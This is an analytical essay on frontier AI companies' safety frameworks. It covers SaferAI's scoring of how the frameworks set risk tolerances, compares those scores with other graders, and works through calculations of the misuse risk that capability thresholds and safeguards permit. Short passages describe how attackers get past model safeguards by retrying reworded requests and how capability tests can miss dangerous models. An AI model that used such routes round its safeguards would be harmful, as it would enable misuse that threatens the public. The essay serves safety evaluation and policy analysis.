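The team applied SaferAI's 65 criteria to each framework, producing 780 scores. For each score they published the passages they relied on, their reasons and a suggested improvement. The commentary is over 100,000 words long and covers a little over 100 pages of company policy. SaferAI changed some figures when it revised the report in 2026, and the figures here are from the revised version. The revised report covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

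### The scores

Total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table ranks the companies by their score for setting a risk tolerance. It omits the criterion for quantifying both severity and probability because every company scored zero on it.

| Company | Tolerance in words | Tolerance with a probability | Setting a tolerance, overall | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
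| Meta | 75% | 10% | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

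Meta scored 75%, 10% and 0% on the three marks for defining a risk tolerance, an average of about 28%. Like ten other companies, it scored 0% for the process of setting one, which lowered its overall tolerance score to 22%. Google DeepMind scored 10% on the consultation criterion because it draws on outside research and industry forums when it reviews its capability thresholds.

Of the 8.75 points available for setting a tolerance, Meta earned about two and the median company about 0.6.

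Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it combined the best mark any company earned on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, 75% for governance and only 23% for setting a risk tolerance. The team suggests that AI companies can borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, but may need new methods to analyze the risks of frontier AI. New methods may well be needed to show that risk stays below a limit, but they seem less necessary for stating the limit, since regulators in other industries have published such numbers for decades.

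### What the companies wrote

Meta earned the highest mark for stating a risk tolerance in words, with a list of "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent". One is "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". Another is an attack in which AI breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. The evidence behind Meta's 10% for a tolerance that includes a probability is much weaker. The company hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits", but the graders noted that Meta does not connect this hope to a tolerance.

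xAI received half marks for its figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. It has no equivalent for a model that escapes control. OpenAI also received half marks. Its framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition earned it 10% for a tolerance with a probability too, although the graders commented that "it is unclear what probability of severe harm they would accept".

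Several companies earned 25% without stating a risk tolerance, although the criterion asks for one set out "clearly and explicitly". The graders found "no explicit reference to a risk tolerance" in Amazon's framework, but they inferred one from its capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also inferred one from Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels" as well, but the graders objected that it never defines those levels.

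Google DeepMind's thresholds earned only 10%. The company describes them as levels at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm", but does not define "severe". It also declines to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) because it considers its thresholds for them exploratory. The graders argued that Google DeepMind should state whatever level it uses for now, since it will operate with one anyway.

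Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a limit on risk than Amazon's in one respect. Its threshold for biological and similar weapons refers to help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood with severity, while Amazon's threshold only describes an ability. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for likelihood or severity, so nobody could apply the threshold without asking the company what it meant. Its lower mark mostly reflects this vagueness, and a vague statement about risk can score below a precise statement about something else.

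NVIDIA and Cohere, which share the lowest tolerance score with Naver, are among the few companies that rate risks by likelihood and severity. NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability, while Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms in words, from low to very high. The low score is fair because neither company has marked a limit on its scale, but either could state a usable tolerance, at least in words, by adding one sentence that sets a limit.

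### Whether these statements are tolerances

Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as a level of risk that developers "commit to not overshoot". xAI's figure and OpenAI's definition do not meet this test, because both define only how severe a harm is. The half marks therefore reward a company for saying which harms it worries about.

Meta has a better claim to a risk tolerance because it names outcomes it wants to rule out, though this is the least exact form of tolerance. But Meta says only that it will "strive to prevent" these outcomes, and elsewhere its framework says safeguards should reduce risk to "moderate" levels. The graders gave this 10% as a standard for safeguards because Meta does not define "moderate". Meta's thresholds also apply only when a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival's model could already do the same, Meta's model could contribute to a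 listed outcome without crossing a threshold. Meta's list can be read generously as a tolerance in words with a large exception, or strictly as a list of the harms its policy covers.

The capability thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the hardest to count as risk tolerances. They trigger safeguards, and a company can set them without deciding how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. The graders also score capability thresholds under a separate criterion, where Anthropic's earned 50%, so companies get credit twice for the same passages.

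If graders credited Meta only for its list of outcomes, Meta would score 20% for setting a tolerance, Google DeepMind 1% and everyone else zero. If they required a probability, Meta would also score zero, and Google DeepMind would lead with the 1% it earned for consulting research and industry forums about its thresholds.

Without the marks for defining a tolerance, no company would lose more than two points. Judging by the published marks and weights, however, the ranking would change in two places. Meta would fall from about 21% to 19%, behind Google DeepMind at about 20%, and xAI, which now ties with NVIDIA at 16%, would fall just behind it. The first change matters more, because Stelling and colleagues single out Meta's lead as a way their ranking differs from others. They attribute that lead to Meta's firmer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release. Those commitments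 do earn Meta points, but its marks for defining a tolerance are worth more than the whole lead.

The tolerance score is also a weak predictor of how a framework scores on everything else. Anthropic has the highest total but a tolerance score of 7%, while Magic has a tolerance score of 9% and one of the lowest totals. Across the twelve companies, the correlation between the tolerance score and the remaining points is about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together exactly. With so few companies, chance could easily produce a correlation that large.

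The data don't settle whether frameworks with a real risk tolerance tend to be better, because no company has stated a tolerance with a probability. The difference between Meta's and Amazon's marks reflects how specifically each company describes bad outcomes or dangerous abilities. Specific descriptions may well be a good sign, but they don't set a limit on risk.

### What changed between Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.0

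Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, while SaferAI was still scoring, so SaferAI could record how the revision changed the marks. Two changes in the new version lowered the framework's mark for stating a risk tolerance in words.

Google DeepMind made several capability thresholds vaguer in version 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, the threshold for models that speed up AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and drops the factor of two. It also replaces two cyberattack thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks with one that has none. The threshold for biological and similar weapons used to mention scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, and now refers to help in unspecified "reference scenarios".

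Google DeepMind also added a provision that was not in version 2.0. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, it may consider how much risk the model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. If another company sells a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

Stelling and colleagues report that the mark fell but do not give the earlier figure. Google DeepMind now has 10%, and the next mark up on their scale is 25%, so it must have had at least 25% before. The criterion is worth 2.33 points out of 100, so the loss was at least 0.35 points. Even if the earlier mark had been 50%, the loss would be less than one point. A provision that could change which models a company releases therefore has little effect on the total score.

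The revision gives some support to the argument that numbers make it visible when a framework is weakened. A reader comparing the two versions can see that a factor of two was removed, whereas a change from one vague phrase to another is harder to judge. But the number described the speed of AI progress, so its removal doesn't show how much more risk, if any, Google DeepMind now accepts. The graders also caution that a company can simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

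Version 3.0 was weaker in some respects but covered more risks. Google DeepMind's thresholds now cover harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control, and it is the only company whose framework covers all four of the risk areas SaferAI looks for. The Future of Life Institute lists the company's additions on manipulation and misalignment as progress. A framework can become broader and less precise at the same time, and whether its grade rises depends on which change the graders weigh more heavily.

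xAI also revised its framework during the assessment, in August 2025. It replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise that outside testers would probe its safeguards. The graders lowered its marks for outside verification, escalation and information sharing, but recorded no effect on its tolerance.

### Other rounds and other graders

SaferAI's ratings from October 2024 are a poor baseline for measuring progress because they drew on more than the frameworks. A company's score may have changed between rounds because it rewrote its framework or because it lost credit for a document that no longer counted. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep the current method fixed so that later rounds can show changes in the frameworks.

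The Future of Life Institute published indexes in December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. These grades cover much more than frameworks, and the July index added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade may have changed for reasons unrelated to its framework.

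The grades for the frameworks domain alone are more comparable to SaferAI's scores. These are the reviewers' average grades in summer 2026 for the five companies in both assessments.

| Company | Framework grade, summer 2026 | SaferAI total | SaferAI total without marks for defining a tolerance | SaferAI tolerance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% | about 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | about 32% | 16% |
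| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | about 20% | 4% |
| Meta | C- | 21% | about 19% | 22% |
| xAI | D | 16% | about 15% | 13% |

SaferAI's ranking matches the institute's exactly when the tolerance marks are left out, but Meta and Google DeepMind swap places when they are included. The tolerance score alone produces a very different order, with Meta first and Google DeepMind last. Five companies are too few to prove much, and the two assessments are not fully independent because SaferAI shared its evidence with the institute. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the tolerance marks bring SaferAI's ranking closer to the judgement of other experts.

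It also supports part of Stelling and colleagues' explanation for the difference over Meta, because Meta does look relatively better when graders concentrate on its framework. Google DeepMind leads Meta by about 0.7 points in the institute's overall grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4, but by only a third of a letter grade in the frameworks domain. On AI Lab Watch's broader scorecard, Google DeepMind had 20% and Meta 5%.

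The Future of Life Institute's framework grades depend on more than published documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet each received a D-, one step below xAI, which has one. The institute says these two grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

In February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment had closed, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy, which SaferAI's revised report does not score. The summer index takes version 3 into account because the institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Anthropic's B- was the best grade in the frameworks domain, even though the institute urged the company to reverse version 3's retreat from its commitments to pause. The B- is not directly comparable with SaferAI's 34% because the two use different scales. The index's reviewers did not grade risk tolerance separately, so the B- does not show whether version 3 did better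 or worse on it.

### How far to trust the marks

SaferAI's reviewers went over the first researcher's marks until few disagreements remained. This helps a team apply its own standard evenly, but it doesn't show whether a different team would give the same marks, because the reviewers started from existing scores. To test that, two groups would have to score the frameworks separately and report how often they agreed, ideally with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Stelling and colleagues report no such test, and acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage satisfies a criterion.

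A disagreement about Meta's list could change the results. Another grader could give it 25%, the mark Amazon received, on the grounds that neither company limits how much risk remains. Meta's tolerance score would then fall from 22% to 9%, level with Magic's, and its total would fall by about 1.2 points.

The graders' published reasons show some uneven marking. On the criterion for a tolerance with a probability, OpenAI received 10% because it had put figures on severe harm, while xAI received nothing even though it had put figures on catastrophic harm. If the graders had treated the two alike, xAI would have tied with OpenAI at 16% for setting a tolerance.

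The marks for consultation have a similar problem. Google DeepMind received 10% because research and industry forums inform its capability thresholds, which the graders treated as tolerances. Anthropic says it chose which capabilities to cover based on commissioned research, experts, forecasters and conversations with other companies. The graders also treated Anthropic's thresholds as an implicit tolerance, but gave it zero because they judged that its outside advice concerned the framework in general.

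The graders also treated provisions on rivals' models unevenly. OpenAI's provision lowered its mark for showing that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance, where the checklist rules out comparisons with rivals, and it ended up with 25%. Google DeepMind's provision lowered its mark for the tolerance itself, but the company kept 50% for showing that risk stays below it, the highest mark of the twelve. That mark is odd, because the graders had found almost no tolerance in Google DeepMind's framework. The framework explained why each level of ability calls for a certain level of security, which is valuable but doesn't compare risk with a limit.

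Some of the company summaries do not match the scores. According to its summary, Amazon provides no risk tolerance for its risk domains, but it received 25% for one. Meta's summary describes its risk thresholds as "more clearly quantitatively defined" than those of others, but Meta scored zero for quantitative thresholds. Google DeepMind's summary lists the naming of its safety councils as a strength, but version 3.0 no longer names them.

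Each of these discrepancies changes a score by a fraction of a point at most, and none would change the overall findings that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that no company has a numerical tolerance. They matter more for the tolerance ranking, where a single mark can move a company several places. Stelling and colleagues deserve credit for publishing enough for outsiders to find such errors, which few graders do.

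### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company, and then graded it. The report discloses this in its footnotes and beside G42's results. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

G42 is a client of SaferAI, and its advisers knew what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, so a high score was likely even if the graders were fair. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from any leniency. G42 has the highest scores, 90% each, for its management risk committee, its outside audits and the standards its security must meet. Those scores also raise the score of a hypothetical company that combines every company's best practices. Without G42, that combined score would fall from 54% to about 52.5%, so the conclusion that companies could do much better by copying one another hardly depends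 on G42.

The tolerance marks show no sign that SaferAI favoured G42, which it had advised on its framework. G42 scored 7%, the same as Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, and SaferAI wrote in its summary that G42's "Risk tolerance lacks precision". SaferAI had publicly proposed numerical tolerances, but G42's framework was published without one. SaferAI does not explain whether it recommended a number or what became of any such advice.

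### Practice behind the text

A framework's score can understate or overstate what a company does in practice. Anthropic published research in 2022 on having testers search a model for harms that nobody had listed in advance. It scored zero for this kind of testing because its framework doesn't mention it, and the graders could not tell whether the company still did it. xAI's framework commits the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report.

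On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these smaller or less advanced competitors. They also suggest that companies far from the frontier may score well because they face less pressure to carry out what they write. A developer whose models are nowhere near helping anyone build a weapon could adopt a very strict limit on that risk without having to restrict its work, and would receive full marks for it.

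The team only assumes that a higher score indicates lower risk. Testing this would require comparing the scores with what companies did when a model approached a threshold, or with independent estimates of the risk their models pose. The evidence on tolerances has a more basic gap, because a company that has set a limit privately gets the same zero as one that has never discussed the question. Only someone with access to internal documents could tell the two apart.

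## What capability thresholds imply when no tolerance is stated

SaferAI's graders credited Amazon and Anthropic with a partial risk tolerance, inferred from the companies' capability thresholds. The inference has a sound basis, because a threshold and its safeguards together determine how much risk remains. However, the published thresholds leave out most of the information an outsider would need to calculate that amount.

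### Calculating the risk that a threshold permits

The calculation needs five quantities: the number of attacks that people attempt each year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI (p₀), the factor by which the model raises that chance (the uplift, u), the share of the added successes that safeguards prevent (s), and the harm that each success does. Leaving harm aside, the yearly risk that the model adds is roughly

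N × p₀ × (u − 1) × (1 − s)

The formula uses u − 1 because some attempts would have succeeded anyway. The earlier formula for the water-supply example wrote p₀ × (u − 1) as a single term, p.

In a hypothetical example, a framework requires safeguards for any model that makes a novice group five times as likely to succeed in a biological attack, and the safeguards must prevent 90% of the successes the model would add. Ten groups try each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI.

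Without the model, the chance of a successful attack is about 1% a year (10 × 0.1%). With the model and no safeguards it is about 5%, so the model adds 4 percentage points. The safeguards remove 90% of that increase, leaving 0.4 points. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the framework allows the company to add a 0.4% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, or four expected deaths a year, though none of these numbers appear in it.

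*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the same subtraction to argue that a model is safe to release. The developer estimates the risk if it withholds the model and the risk if it releases the model without safeguards, then lowers the second estimate according to how well the safeguards perform in tests. The tests measure how long users would need to find a way around the safeguards, and the developer estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long.

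Time is a better measure than the share of requests a filter blocks. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and an attacker tries twenty different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%, assuming the tries are independent. Outsiders therefore could not determine s from a published 90% block rate.

The invented framework also permits more risk than the 0.4%. A model that raises the chance of success 4.9 times falls just below the threshold, so the company may release it without safeguards, which would add 3.9 percentage points of risk. A model that raises the chance twentyfold would add 1.9 points even with the safeguards, unless the framework had a higher threshold with stricter requirements. The implied tolerance is the largest risk the rules allow, which here is at least 3.9%. The water-supply developer avoided this problem by deriving its threshold and its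 safeguards from one limit, so its weaker models carried a risk of 0.05% a year and its stronger models, with safeguards, 0.06%.

The calculated 3.9% is the risk that the company's rules permit, which may be far higher than the risk its leaders would knowingly accept. This is one reason why an inferred tolerance is a poor substitute for a stated one.

### How far apart the answers can be

Most frameworks describe uplift and safeguards in words. In the invented example, "significant" uplift could mean anything from a doubling to a tenfold increase, and "appropriate" safeguards could prevent anywhere from 50% to 99% of the added successes. The table shows the risk that a model above the threshold would add each year across these ranges.

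| Uplift | Safeguards prevent 99% | Safeguards prevent 90% | Safeguards prevent 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 times | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 times | 0.09% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The largest figure is 450 times the smallest, and all the figures are consistent with the same vaguely worded threshold. Uncertainty about safeguards accounts for a factor of 50 and uncertainty about uplift for a factor of 9. A company that published only its safeguard standard, say 90%, would narrow the range to between 0.1% and 0.9%. The safeguard standard is also the quantity the company controls most.

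The table fixes the number of attackers at ten. If that number could be anywhere from one to a hundred, the expected number of added attacks would range from one every 100,000 years to almost one every two years.

An uplift factor also means little without the starting chance. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want companies to express added risk in absolute terms. In the invented example, a fivefold uplift adds 4 percentage points a year before safeguards. If each attempt had started with a one-in-a-million chance, the same uplift would have added 0.004 points.

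A model's uplift factor also varies by attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates lone actors, who gain information but still lack practical skill, from organised groups that can pool skills and equipment. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Insiders can bypass a model's safeguards, which lowers s as well. A full calculation would add up the risk from each kind of attacker. The paper also warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials, so an analyst cannot simply combine the two.

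### Three published thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two steps that its members' frameworks share. A capability threshold identifies models that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. A second test determines whether a model that has crossed the threshold is safe enough to release with safeguards in place. A risk tolerance would belong in this second test. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate the risks", and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". None of these criteria includes a percentage that would tell an outsider how much risk is acceptable.

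Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 10% on their criterion for showing that risk stays below the tolerance. Microsoft clearly acknowledges that thresholds and safeguards work together to reduce risk to an acceptable level, but it offers no risk modelling to show that its own thresholds and safeguards achieve this.

The next table applies the method to three thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quoted in July 2026: OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons (April 2025), Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks (September 2025), and the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (version 3.2 of its policy, April 2026).

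| Input | OpenAI, weapons | Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Anthropic, weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Success without the model | Tools available in 2021, no rate | "Without generative AI", no rate | No baseline in the wording |
| Uplift | "Meaningful" help to novices | "Sufficient" | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
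| Standard for safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case the company judges adequate (version 2.0) | No "significant increase in likelihood" of catastrophic harm |
| Harm per success | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe", no figure | "Catastrophic", no figure |

OpenAI's threshold supplies the most information. Its baseline is fixed, so researchers could measure uplift on particular tasks by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the tools of 2021. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such trials are common for biological and similar weapons because reliable risk estimates are lacking. The trials would fill in one row of the table. They would not supply the number of attackers, their chance of success without AI, or the share of added successes that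 "sufficient" safeguards prevent.

Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Like the company's threshold for biological weapons, this looks closer to a tolerance because it refers to expected harm. But suppose that "severe" means 1,000 deaths. Read literally, a model would cross the threshold only if it added 1,000 expected deaths a year, which would take a near-certain attack of that size every year or a 10% annual chance of one that killed 10,000 people. Even the invented model with a tenfold uplift and no safeguards would stay below the threshold, because it adds only 90 expected deaths. Google DeepMind presumably means that the model makes attacks of severe size more likely, but the threshold doesn't specify how large an increase in likelihood is "sufficient".

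Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy comes closest to a limit on risk. It calls for "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. A figure for "significant" would make this a tolerance for marginal risk, but the policy gives none, so the company decides case by case. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. For the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic conceded that many models already give "significant help" if the words are read literally. It added that this reading does not match the risks the policy is meant to address, and that it would probably revise the wording. Outsiders cannot infer a tolerance from the wording of a threshold that the company does not apply literally.

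Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from version 3.0 of its framework. The company still tests for them, but the framework as written permits any level of that risk. OpenAI's cyber threshold names abilities such as automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

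### When the baseline depends on competitors

Even a fully quantified threshold would not set a fixed limit on risk if the company could change the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compare their risk with that of rivals' models.

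Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting the government. By May 2025 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 clause is stricter. To lower its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's "uniquely enable" test builds this comparison into the threshold itself.

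In the invented example, suppose that a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards and all ten groups use it. The chance of a successful attack is now 5% a year, whatever the first company does. Compared with a world without AI, the company's own model would add 0.4 percentage points with its safeguards and 4 without them, but compared with a world that contains the rival's model, it would add nothing in either case. A company that used the rival's model as its baseline could therefore drop its safeguards without changing its framework, and the risk it permits would rise tenfold.

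The companies reasonably argue that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards cost money and protect almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed in 2023, for example, could handicap a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker protections, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

Williams and colleagues reply that total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's unsafe model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together, and that these conditions often fail. Suppose that only five of the ten groups know about the rival's model, and the other five use the first company's. With safeguards on the first company's model, the total risk is about 3.2% a year, with 2.5% coming from the groups using the rival's model and 0.7% from the others. If the company drops its safeguards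 because the rival has none, the total rises to 5%. This increase of 1.8 percentage points is more than four times what the original rules allowed a safeguarded model to add.

The company would also have to judge whether its rival's model has crossed the threshold, which developers struggle to do even for their own models. It would need to know which safeguards the rival uses, and some of these are confidential or invisible from outside. Errors in either judgement could lead it to lower its own safeguards when it shouldn't, and competitive pressure would make those errors more likely.

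OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, which limits the added risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the rival's safeguards prevented 50% of added successes, OpenAI could in principle weaken its own until they prevented just over 50%. In the invented example, its model would then add almost 2 points a year instead of 0.4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, depending on what counts as a "meaningful" increase.

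Small increases in risk can also add up across releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If a limit lets each release add 0.4 points to the risk from models already on the market, ten releases could add 4 points in total without any of them exceeding the limit. Ziosi and colleagues credit this "boiling frog" warning to Alaga and Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* proposes that developers specify which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. It also found that developers are inconsistent about specifying the baseline.

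Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to keep safety standards from being lowered. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

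The moving baseline matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes intensive review for open releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. Under that rule, the same model would need less scrutiny a year later because the leading models had improved. The paper acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm may follow, and that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

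### The argument that frameworks imply unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that if a framework permits some risk without estimating it, its writers must believe more than anyone could know. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though each piece represents only the views of its named writers. The three reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in versions from December 2023 to March 2025, most of which the companies have since replaced.

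Collman and colleagues base their argument on how the frameworks work. A company lists the dangerous abilities it can think of, tests for them, and adds safeguards when a test detects one. If it then goes ahead, it treats unlisted dangers, abilities its tests missed and silent safeguard failures as small enough to ignore. Nobody understands frontier models well enough to be sure of that, so the company's confidence is unjustified. One of their examples is Anthropic, which promised to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat poses substantial risk, but left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk from such models was below some percentage, but they do not accept a lack of understanding as a reason for leaving them out.

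The 0.4% figure in the invented example assumed that the company always notices when a model crosses the threshold. If its tests missed a dangerous model 10% of the time, the company would release one in ten dangerous models without safeguards, and the average added risk would be 0.76 points a year (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 4), almost double. A miss rate of 1% would raise it only to about 0.44. Using the 0.4% figure without qualification therefore assumes that the tests almost never fail.

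There is evidence that capability tests can understate what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues describe a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that researchers use to test AI systems. Performance improved by up to 59% when the systems could process ten times as much text, and showed no sign of levelling off, so a test with a small budget understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. Running only a few trials also leaves the success rate uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten trials, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. A model that failed all ten could still have a true rate of up to about 31%.

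The claim about overconfidence is weaker. A company that states no risk estimate might believe the remaining risk is tiny, or it might believe the risk is 5% and go ahead because it expects large benefits. The second company may be reckless, but it isn't overconfident, and both could publish the same framework. Collman and colleagues allow for the second kind of company, since they ask developers either to stop or to explain why continuing is worthwhile. Their argument shows that a framework permits more risk than its listed threats suggest. To show that a company is overconfident, one would also have to know that it intended the risk to be low.

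Some of their factual claims are also too sweeping. They write that none of the frameworks states an acceptable level of residual risk, but they later treat OpenAI's 2023 rule as a qualitative example of one, because it let the company keep developing models that it rated "high" risk after safeguards. They consider that level much too high, though better than stating none. They also credit Google DeepMind with planning to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities, which seems inconsistent with their claim that no framework provides for probabilities. On numerical limits, however, Stelling and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their later review of twelve companies.

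Their remedy is for developers to publish the total risk they expect to cause, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the residual risk they would accept, with an explanation of each number. They think the framework need not contain these numbers, which would change as understanding improved, as long as it commits the company to a process for producing them. They would also accept disclosure in closed sessions to auditors and regulators who had the power to halt dangerous work. Neither arrangement would earn much credit under SaferAI's criteria (Stelling and colleagues), which reward numbers in the published framework.

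Collman and colleagues respond to the worry about false precision by arguing that even a guess is informative, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 0.2% chance. For dangers that nobody has thought of, they would accept a bare estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe. This would give critics something to dispute, but graders could not tell a careful 5% from a careless one. Collman and colleagues think that extinction-level disasters from frontier research are very likely. They expect honest estimates to show that continued scaling is reckless, to discourage investors, and to lead policymakers to question whether the companies should exist at all. Readers who doubt that prediction can still accept the point about test errors.

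### What quantitative risk models can support

Researchers have begun to estimate the missing inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI.

Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. It used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, and an outside expert reviewed each model. It then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems solved harder problems on two hacking benchmarks. *A Methodology for Quantitative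 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure.

For one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the other scenarios, the team had language models act as experts. Computer simulations drew repeatedly from the estimates and combined them into a range of yearly damage for each scenario.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The estimates varied most for the factors that are needed to set a tolerance and that companies know least about. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about probabilities of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark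 tasks got harder. The simulated experts agreed closely with the human experts on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities. They were also less uncertain, which is a concern because they supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They hope that publishing the numbers will let experts find out exactly where they disagree. It is also hard to derive a tolerance from these models because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, which sets s to zero in the formula above. The models could supply the other inputs, but a company would have to add its own evidence about safeguards.

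Anterola and colleagues accounted for safeguards with a multiplier for how exposed a model is under different forms of release. They estimated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber damage with ordinary public access. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level, preventing roughly 98.5% of the added harm. A company that released such a model with safeguards that prevented 90% of the harm would, on these figures, be accepting about $6.8 billion of damage a year.

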